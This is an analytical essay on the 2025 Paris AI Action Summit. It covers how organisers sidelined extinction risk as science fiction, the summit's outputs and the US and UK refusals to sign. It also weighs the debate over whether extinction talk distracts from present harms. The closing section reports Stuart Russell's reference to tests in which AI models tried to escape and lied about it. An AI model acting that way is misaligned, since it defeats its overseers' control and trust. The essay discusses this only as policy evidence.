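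### Did the French get the phrase from Li?

Li and the French organisers both wanted open software and public testing, preferred to regulate uses of AI, and feared that a few companies would control the technology. Bouverot said on the podcast that testing AI was like testing a medicine, which doctors can trust without fully understanding how it works. Li had made a similar point about ibuprofen that spring.

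Li and the French officials set extinction aside for different reasons. Li argued that AI is a tool without intentions or consciousness. The French officials based their case on the state of the evidence and on what a large meeting could usefully discuss. Their position is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on any view about machine minds, though new evidence would be enough to overturn it. France also had an industry to promote. Bouverot told the MPs on 5 February that one clear aim of the summit was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

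The dates make it unlikely that the French took the idea from Li. In March 2024, almost a year before Li's article in the Financial Times, the commission was attacking "horror scenarios" and Piednoir was contrasting science fiction with action. Li's main policy texts of 2024 did not yet use the phrase. Bouverot did know of Li's work, since she mentioned Li's appeal to President Biden at the March 2024 hearing, but she was discussing American companies buying up public research. Critics of Bletchley had been complaining about science fiction since 2023, so the French and Li could easily have picked up the idea independently.

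The one sign of a closer link is a set of banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The wording is almost identical to Li's slogan, and much closer to it than anything Bouverot is on record as saying. The account is probably right, since other guests could easily have contradicted such a specific detail, but it comes only from two critics of the summit, who don't say who chose the text. They also put the words "exaggerated anxieties" in quotation marks without naming a speaker, so those words should not be attributed to a French official. If the banners were there, the organisers had adopted the slogan by the time Li spoke, whether they took it from her article or she took it from them.

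## How did this view of risk shape the summit?

The organisers' view of risk mainly affected what they left out. They kept cyber attacks and disinformation on the official agenda but dropped loss of control over AI. Their view explains much less about the rest of the summit, where France was looking for investors and a new American government was setting out its own policy.

### Safety on the agenda

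Five working groups, each led by an envoy, prepared the summit from the summer of 2024. Sana de Courcelles led the group on the future of work, Roxanne Varza the one on innovation and culture, Henri Verdier the one on global governance, and Martin Tisné the one on public-interest AI, the summit's term for open data, tools and models that serve the public rather than mainly profit. Safety, which had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, fell under the fifth group, on trust, led by Guillaume Poupard.

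According to the AI Action Summit press kit, Poupard's group brought together more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the group's job as improving what the Bletchley and Seoul summits had set up, including the network of national AI safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' safety commitments. But the group also had to deal with cybersecurity, disinformation, ethics and discrimination, so it spent only part of its time on the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

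The organisers were willing to prepare for familiar kinds of disaster. They planned a half-day exercise for 11 February in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would work through cyber attacks involving AI. The press kit includes no similar exercise for an AI system that its operators could not control.

### What the summit launched

The main product of Tisné's group was a foundation called Current AI. Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that its purpose was to create "public goods" in AI, meaning things anyone can use, such as a well-organised set of medical data. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) listed the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among those providing the first $400 million. The founders planned to open up public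 and private datasets and pay for open-source tools.

The founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, so they started with about a sixth of that. At the hearing on 5 February, the chairman of the foreign affairs committee treated the target as money already raised, describing the new foundation as having €2.5 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes.

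Tisné wrote in the press kit that for AI to fulfil its potential, "society must remain in control". He was worried that a small group of companies was making choices about AI that belonged to everyone, though at Bletchley the same words could have been a warning about losing control of AI itself. A foundation that pays for open data can help with the first problem, but it does little to stop an AI system from evading its operators.

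The summit also produced a coalition for sustainable AI, which united leading companies in the sector, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Bouverot told the MPs that the coalition would also promote more economical models and hardware. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to track AI's electricity use, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives its opening date as 10 April. Governments discussed AI's energy use at an AI summit for the first time but, as CSIS pointed out, made no substantial commitments to reduce it.

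ROOST (Repository of Robust Open Online Safety Tools), led by Camille François, also launched at the summit. Rob Reich, the Stanford HAI fellow who had called dismissing safety "a dangerous myopia", considered it the summit's bright spot because it combined openness with safety. As its name indicates, however, ROOST deals with online safety, which is a different problem from keeping control of advanced AI.

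All of this was small beside the €109 billion of private investment that Macron had announced on television, which was more than 200 times Current AI's first funding. In his speech closing the first day, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he said the money would pay largely for data centres, for which officials had found 35 sites. He contrasted Donald Trump's slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug" in France. The country had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the previous year, he said, most of its power was nuclear, and investors could connect to it straight away.

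Macron also promised faster permits. He said the state would do for data centres and for bringing AI products to market what it had done to rebuild Notre-Dame: set a deadline, simplify the procedures and put one person in charge. He left regulation and the public interest for the leaders' session the next day. CSIS noted that when he described a European model of AI, he mentioned copyright, creativity and children, but not safety or fundamental rights, on which the EU had built its own policy since 2020. Von der Leyen then announced a European programme totalling €200 billion, including a private pledge of €150 billion.

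The company leaders in the Grand Palais were even more enthusiastic. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. OpenAI executives told Axios that governments asked more in private meetings about building large data centres than about safety. This is a biased sample, because OpenAI needs data centres and was presumably meeting the officials most eager to have them, but it fits what Macron was saying in public.

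### The safety report and the Seoul promises

The International AI Safety Report had little place in the official programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit and wrote the critical commentary for RUSI, recalled that the report was discussed in a back room. Organisations that wanted to present security threats or company safety frameworks had to hurriedly arrange their own events in hotels around Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed with the summit and may have chosen the details that best supported his criticism, but CSIS also found that safety was mostly discussed at side events.

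The British technology trade body techUK gave the report more prominence, listing it first among the summit's results in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* That is generous to Paris, since governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley and published it before the summit began. The leaders in Paris could have added a response, but their final statement does not mention the report. It does mention the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations was planning, so the leaders had no general objection to citing scientific advice.

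Companies had promised at Seoul to have safety frameworks ready by the time of the summit, and the organisers had said in the press kit that they would take stock of such commitments. According to CSIS, many of the companies kept this promise, but none presented its framework at the summit. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

A public review would have put useful pressure on the companies that had published nothing. It might also have embarrassed the host, because the French company Mistral had signed in Seoul but was still missing from METR's list of published policies in December 2025. There is no evidence that the organisers avoided a review for that reason. They may just have thought, as Bouverot did, that "frontier models" would interest few people outside the field.

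### The Paris statement

The final declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, covers digital divides, jobs, energy, market concentration and international cooperation in about two pages. One paragraph near the end addresses safety. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories affirm that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue working on transparency.

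The Paris statement uses the word "risk" only in that sentence about information. It contains none of the Bletchley Declaration's references to catastrophic harm, misuse, problems of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also does not mention the safety institutes, the testing of advanced models, or any duty for the companies that build them. The signatories did want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but those words appear only in a long list of adjectives.

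The Paris summit had a broader subject than Bletchley, so severe risks were bound to get less space in its statement. By commending the earlier summits, the governments at least did not retract what they had agreed there. But they could still have included a sentence about severe risks, since they had space to mention the 2025 World AI Conference and a forum in Thailand.

Governments had also settled the wording on safety before anyone gave a speech in the Grand Palais, so neither Li's speech nor Vance's can have changed it. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft circulated on 7 February, already has the safety paragraph in its final form. The main change after that was to a sentence about governance. In the draft, participants said they had worked towards a map of existing efforts, while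 in the final text they only took note of such efforts. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts range from 57 to 61 countries, probably because some signed late. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Canadian list, although that doesn't prove they refused to sign.

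### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on 11 February, when the text was complete. He said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, which he called the title of the conference a couple of years earlier (transcript in Vance 2025, *Remarks*). He thought governments were too self-conscious and too averse to risk in responding to new technology, and that AI called for the opposite.

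He said the United States would keep its lead in AI and be the partner that other countries chose, and that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said AI would create jobs for American workers, because it would make people more productive and "never replace human beings".

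Vance spent much of the speech complaining about Europe. He objected to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on what online platforms must do about harmful content, because he thought it made American companies police opinions. He said that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, imposed such high legal costs on small firms that some blocked European users. He also warned countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. Vance left without hearing von der Leyen, who spoke next.

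The Washington Times (2025) quotes Vance as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." His conclusion suited people who thought extinction was science fiction, but his reasons were different. Li had argued from the nature of machines, and Bouverot from the state of the evidence. Vance argued that caution would make America lose its lead and, by restricting newcomers, "unfairly benefit incumbents". Someone who thought AI very dangerous could accept his point about America's lead and still want safety rules, but Vance wasn't proposing them.

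### Why two governments refused to sign

The American government did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cited reports that it disliked the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment, and the emphasis on multilateral institutions. Torchio (2025) wrote in *The Paris Summit* that the American delegation had objected to any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or a role for the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the same three objections, citing a report in The Times from the first day of the summit.

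If that report is right, France resisted on two of the three points, the two that mattered to it. The final statement mentions both the United Nations and the environment. It doesn't mention existential risk, but that was also missing from the draft on 7 February, and the French had been avoiding the subject since the previous year. The Americans may have asked for the omission before the EU governments endorsed the draft, since Trump had taken office on 20 January. But more likely they were demanding something the French were already happy to give.

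The British explanation was almost the opposite of the American one. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

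Some observers were not convinced by the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could not easily tell which part of the text the government objected to (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). John Tasioulas, an Oxford professor who welcomed the statement's move away from existential threats, thought that one British motive was to align with the United States (University of Oxford, *Expert Comment*). A Downing Street spokesman denied this, saying "This isn't about the US" and that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*).

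Britain's complaint about security may well have been sincere, because the statement contains almost nothing on the subject. But Britain could have signed and asked for stronger language, as many governments do with non-binding declarations, and it never published the wording it would have accepted. Its refusal therefore isn't good evidence that it was defending the Bletchley agenda. It is at least as plausible that it wanted to avoid a public disagreement with Washington.

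### What caused the shift?

Reich described three "tributaries" that merged in Paris and shifted governments' attention from risk to opportunity and national self-interest. They were France's ambition to prove that Europe could do more than regulate American companies, the open-source movement, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just come close to matching the best American models at what seemed to be a fraction of the cost. Reich did not list the claim that extinction is science fiction among the causes.

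The order of events helps to test this account. These decisions came before Li's article in the Financial Times:

- Macron decided to host the summit more than a year in advance, after Bletchley, according to Bouverot.
- The name "AI Action Summit" was in use by May 2024.
- The five working groups, with safety inside one of them, began meeting that summer.

The French had designed the summit months before Li gave the opening speech, so she can't have caused its turn away from safety. Her article and speech gave them a memorable phrase from a distinguished scientist. DeepSeek and the Trump administration also came too late to affect the design. When an MP suggested on 5 February that a round table on "efficient" governance had borrowed its title from Elon Musk's new department in Washington, Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight.

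French ambition was there from the start, and it explains more than any other cause. It accounts for the size of the guest list, the business day for entrepreneurs, the investment announcements and the speech about electricity. A president who wants investors to build data centres has little reason to open the event with a warning about the possible dangers of the AI they would run. But ambition doesn't explain everything, because the organisers also put considerable effort into jobs and energy use, which don't attract investors either.

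Support for open source is a less obvious cause. It bears on extinction because a company can't take back a powerful model after publishing it, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. If such a model could cause a catastrophe, publishing it might be an irreversible mistake. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the MPs that Google had kept its most powerful model closed to control how people used it. France had backed Mistral and other open developers, so it had a practical interest in believing that the worst dangers were remote. That interest is a reason to want better arguments for the belief than the French commission gave, though it doesn't make the belief false.

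DeepSeek strengthened the bet on open models. After its release in January 2025, the share price of Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent. Bouverot told the MPs that DeepSeek showed open source to be a cheaper and more competitive route for newcomers. Julien Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser, pointed out that DeepSeek had not published all its data, so the model was not purely open. Some people in France suspected that large companies talked about safety to keep competitors out. Reich thought DeepSeek's success had demolished that idea, presumably because a small newcomer had caught up despite the talk. This is a fair point about what had happened so far, but it doesn't show that future safety rules would be harmless to small firms.

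Companies were also lobbying for lighter rules. The EU's AI Act had become law in 2024, and European officials were still working out how to apply it. Tabaka complained to the MPs that unstable European rules were holding back investment in data centres. On the Saturday before the summit, Sam Altman wrote in Le Monde that "we have to allow innovators to innovate" (quoted in Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*). Two days later, Macron promised to simplify regulation and bring Europe back in line with the rest of the world. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, spoke more cautiously of balancing innovation against "the most serious risks".

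The companies asked for simpler rules and were promised them, but that doesn't prove that their lobbying changed anyone's mind. Macron had his own reasons for wanting data centres. Lobbying also explains the promise to simplify better than it explains the silence about loss of control.

The new American government had the most influence on how the summit ended. Vance's speech and the two refusals to sign turned a bland declaration into a diplomatic failure. Because many reports led with Vance, the summit also looked more hostile to safety than its organisers had intended. CSIS thought that the long guest list also made consensus much harder to reach, and a text that so many governments can accept will usually be vague about everything.

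The framing is still needed to explain why the organisers included some risks and not others. If the French had cared only about investment, they could easily have added a paragraph on severe risks, as the governments at Seoul had done nine months earlier, even though they too had widened the agenda. The organisers in Paris kept the serious risks of malicious use in their plans but left out loss of control. Investors would hardly have noticed the difference, but it is what one would expect from officials who thought that misuse was a real risk and that there was no evidence of AI escaping control.

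Conviction and interest are hard to separate here, since the officials who found extinction far-fetched also had a national industry to promote.

 

Framing the risk of extinction as science fiction gave the organisers a respectable reason to leave it out of the summit, though this framing did not produce the summit's optimism.

### The renamed safety institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had both created AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Within days of the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Reich presented the change as the mood in Paris spreading abroad. The American government later also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

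The summit probably had little influence on the British name change. Governments rarely rename a public body in a few days, and British officials were already stressing national security when they refused to sign the statement on 11 February. The new name fits that policy and may also have been meant to please the US government. British ministers also had not dismissed loss of control as fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

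The case for French influence is even weaker in America. According to CSIS, rumours that the American institute would drop the word "safety" from its name were already circulating at the summit. Vance said in his speech that the administration was preparing an AI plan that avoided an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", following an executive order that Trump had signed before the summit. France itself had recently set up a safety institute, which Torchio lists with those of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada.

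## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many people who welcomed the broader agenda in Paris thought talk of extinction was harmful as well as far-fetched, because it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. This gave the organisers a moral reason to drop the subject, one more appealing than the wish to attract investors. The argument has some force for summits, because their time is limited. But experiments have not shown that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs, and the Paris summit produced no binding commitments on present harms, even with extinction off the agenda.

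### Who made the argument?

Shortly before the summit, Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that concern about existential risk had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns". She also thought that much of this talk didn't tell policymakers what they could do now. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". She had made a similar argument in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI were in the news. In *No need to wait for the future*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) compared the visions those warnings evoked to science-fiction blockbusters and argued that the danger was already here.

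Mitchell makes a good practical point. A lawmaker can order a bank to check its lending software for bias, but writing rules for a system that doesn't exist yet is much harder. Still, governments had found a way to act on severe risks, as the companies' promises at Seoul show.

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Kamala Harris (2023) wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and she did not say that one danger distracted from another. She said that AI-designed bioweapons and huge cyber attacks were profound threats that "demand global action". She also described an old man who loses his health cover, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not existential for them. Her examples show how an ordinary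 injustice can ruin a life, but if "existential" covers them too, the word no longer distinguishes harms that a court or an official can put right from extinction, which nobody could.

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who sat on the summit's steering committee, spoke at Macron's dinner at the Élysée on 10 February, with Vance among the guests. In Nelson (2025), *Three Fallacies*, she rejected three common beliefs about AI:

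- The purpose of AI is efficiency and scale. Nelson said its purpose should be to benefit people.
- AI forces a choice between safety and progress, or between rights and innovation. Nelson replied that environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter.
- AI is bound to bring great public benefits. Nelson said that governments and citizens would have to work for them.

She said she was concerned about discrimination, threats to security and damage to social cohesion. She never mentioned extinction or complained that it distracted anyone, so she was arguing for taking present harms seriously, not against worrying about catastrophe. If she was answering anyone, it was the AI enthusiasts in the room.

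In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, went much further. He thought the summit's lasting result was the chance to "once and for all marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI". In his account, politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the elastic term "AI safety", which let them work on real dangers while placating people who feared extinction. The dangers he considered real included AI that helps amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyber attack. He wanted public institutes to keep testing models for these, and he thought America and Britain should have signed the Paris statement to confirm that speculative risks no longer counted.

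MacCarthy's list of real dangers includes misuse, one of the Bletchley summit's two subjects, so he was mainly asking governments to drop the other, loss of control. His own account of events gives little support to his claim that extinction had "always been a distraction". In late 2023, when fear of extinction was prominent, Britain and America created the testing institutes he admired, and he says they spent their time on the dangers he thought real. The Paris statement that he wanted both countries to sign mentions neither biological weapons nor cyber attacks.

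In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models need governing.

Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" can mean that it changes what the public worries about, that it uses up officials' time and money, or that it serves large companies. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

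### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

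The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. They had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

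Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown.

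| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5)* | not asked | +0.25 (1–5)*; +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5)* | not asked | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not asked | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | not asked | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

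An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). When the researchers repeated the question with a larger sample, the effect had the opposite sign and was too small to distinguish from zero.

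Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In every group of the third study, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them did not take the scenario literally.

These experiments have several limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for two years. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines may have raised concern about immediate harms in the first study simply because any bad news about AI makes people uneasy. More importantly, participants can rate every danger nine out of ten. A ranking forces them to choose, which is closer to what critics mean by crowding out. The first two studies included rankings,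 but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

The results are still evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have limited time and money. At a two-day summit, a session on runaway AI takes the place of a session on something else, however many things the delegates worry about. Officials could also spend all their time on extinction while the public went on worrying about jobs. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), draws the same distinction, accepting the survey result but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

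### Officials' time and money

Bletchley is the clearest example of extinction risk crowding out present harms, because the British government deliberately limited the agenda to the dangers of frontier AI. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*..., a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material. The committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out.

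Outside the summits, the evidence is weaker. In *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't...*, Grunewald (2023) looked at new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and the funding of organisations that work on current harms. Grunewald found some evidence that concern about extinction had not reduced attention or resources for these harms, but considered no single piece of it conclusive.

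*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from what politicians had done. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Californian bill about catastrophic risk, but signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check these examples. They show that governments can deal with both subjects, but governments might still have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

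At first, Britain's AI Security Institute looks like a case of extreme risks crowding out present harms. Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025), but they kept loss of control among its concerns. A ministerial statement cites Bengio's safety report and says that Britain cannot afford to ignore risks from "the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

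So the institute stopped working on bias but kept working on the danger that critics call science fiction. However, the timing doesn't fit well with the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The institute's remit included bias when extinction was at the top of the agenda, and ministers removed it just after a summit that had ignored extinction. They mentioned freedom of speech in the same phrase, days after Vance had complained in Paris about censorship, so American politics may explain the decision better than a shortage of staff.

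Calling extinction risk a "distraction" also assumes that the risk is negligible, which is what the two sides disagree about. Any time officials spend on it is wasted if AI cannot cause extinction, but a few hours are easily justified if there is a serious chance that it can. Grunewald eventually concluded that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreeing on that would also settle the argument about distraction.

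### Does it serve large companies?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from the fear of extinction. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American in 2023, complained that "AI doomers" cited junk science, some of it from Microsoft and OpenAI, to focus the world on "the fantasy of all-powerful machines". They wanted policymakers to rely on research into actual harms. An editorial in Nature the same year argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race to develop AI and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of rules.

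Warnings about extinction could help AI companies attract investment, and could let executives look responsible by talking about distant dangers without having to fix their current products. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. They add that powerful industries usually play down their dangers, as tobacco companies did, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. That last point is less convincing, because a company can call for regulation in general and still oppose a particular law. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement in 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year.

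In Paris, the companies did very well without any talk of extinction. Altman told Axios that people were excited and that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and often criticise the power of technology companies, attended as delegates. They thought "the false urgency of the global AI arms race" was about to push aside the summit's goal of promoting AI in the public interest (Kak and Myers West, *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*). Companies can evidently profit from fear, optimism or national rivalry, so their profits are poor evidence about which of these is justified. Vance shared the critics' suspicion of large companies but used it to argue for fewer rules.

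### What present harms gained in Paris

Present harms got more discussion in Paris than at Bletchley but no binding commitments, which is not what we would expect if talk of extinction had been holding back action on them. A Reuters report on Allwork.Space (2025) had already described the draft statement as non-binding, and the final text creates no enforceable duties.

Workers gained the most from the summit. In the copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the governments recognise that more needs to be known about AI's effects on jobs and propose a network of observatories to study them. More than 70 employers signed a separate pledge, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The pledge, published by the French Ministry of Labour as *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025),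 commits companies to involve workers' representatives in decisions about AI, train staff, guard against digital surveillance and require living wages for the people who label data for AI systems.

The pledge includes no penalties. An international group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, which companies could then use to assess themselves in time for the G7 summit that France would host in 2026. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, welcomed the pledge but said it was "not a replacement for regulation". She had warned in remarks for the summit that even modest projections showed AI displacing many millions of workers within five years.

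Bias was less prominent in the Paris statement than in the Bletchley Declaration, which had mentioned it by name. The Paris statement refers to human rights, gender equality and inequality between countries, but does not use the word "bias". The employers' pledge very ambitiously asks companies to ensure that AI "eliminates biases in recruitment", but doesn't explain how they could do this.

The Paris declaration addressed disinformation in a single sentence about "information integrity". Reporters Without Borders welcomed the sentence, because the Seoul declaration had not mentioned the subject, but criticised the lack of practical steps (Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*). It also regretted that the European Union was dropping its AI liability directive, a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm from AI.

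In October 2025, 29 governments adopted another declaration in Paris, on information integrity and independent media, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Twenty-nine governments join forces in defense of access to free and reliable*... (2025). In the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Declaration on Multilateral Action for Information Integrity and Independent Media* (2025), they promise to strengthen support for reliable information, "including financing as appropriate". About half as many governments made this political promise as had signed the summit statement.

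To address AI's environmental effects, the summit launched the energy observatory and the sustainability coalition. An unsigned article from eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, points out that the summit statement leaves out climate and concentrates on energy, which suited France because it has so much nuclear power. The article still describes the summit as a success because the statement gave more weight to jobs, consumer protection and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. The statement does give these topics more attention, but it says only that countries should avoid market concentration, without explaining how.

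People who attended had different impressions. In his commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted", even though it needed "no flights of fancy". The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that many discussions had been about steering AI in a more socially useful direction, which he found "like a breath of fresh air" (Acemoglu (2025)). Both could be right, since a guest could easily spend two days in sessions about work and energy while the speeches that made the news were about data centres.

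The Paris summit is only a rough test, because none of these summits has imposed binding obligations. Dropping the topic of extinction may well have freed some time to discuss jobs and energy. But it did not make governments or companies more willing to accept obligations, so the main obstacle must have been something else, most likely the enthusiasm for investment and American hostility to regulation.

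### Can governments do both?

Yoshua Bengio answered the distraction claim several months before the Paris summit, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He recalled that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labour, or to ignore long-term warming because people need flood defences now. He said he would understand the request if somebody had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he had not heard one. His earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* proposed a single set of rules for all of AI's harms, with human rights at its core.

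Bengio also thought the two groups were natural allies, since both wanted public oversight of AI and faced the same lobbyists. The history of Biden's executive order supports his view. The order included measures on bias and fraud, and it required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe both lost protections.

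Some of the work on present harms and extinction risk overlaps. An inspector with access to a company's model could check it for bias as well as for dangerous abilities. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction can also want opposite policies, for example on whether companies should publish their most capable models.

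Bengio's climate comparison works better for public debate than for a crowded summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares many of his fears, thought it would be a mistake to put extreme risks back on the agenda of the next summit, in India, alongside inclusion and social harms, because he expected confusion, friction between the groups and weaker agreements. He wanted a separate process for the security of the most advanced models, with its own experts. The topics would then no longer compete for time at a single meeting, though the same ministers would still have to fund both.

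## How did researchers worried about catastrophic risk answer?

In reply to the summit's organisers, researchers who wanted governments to act immediately against catastrophic AI risk mainly argued that experiments had already shown early signs of AI evading human control, and that far more capable systems might arrive within a few years. Their criticism did not change the summit statement. They disagreed among themselves about what governments should do, and several eminent scientists who spoke in Paris that week thought the industry's predictions were wrong.

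### Before the summit

The magazine article in which Bouverot said there was no evidence of AI escaping human control also quoted Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who disagreed. Russell said people concerned about safety believed France had made it a lower priority, apparently to show companies that they would face no obligations there. He pointed to recent tests in which AI models had tried to escape and lied about it. Bengio said nobody could now dismiss the possibility as science fiction, and that it was severe enough to justify precaution. He also said he fully embraced the organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits around the world, so he wanted them to add this risk to their existing agenda.

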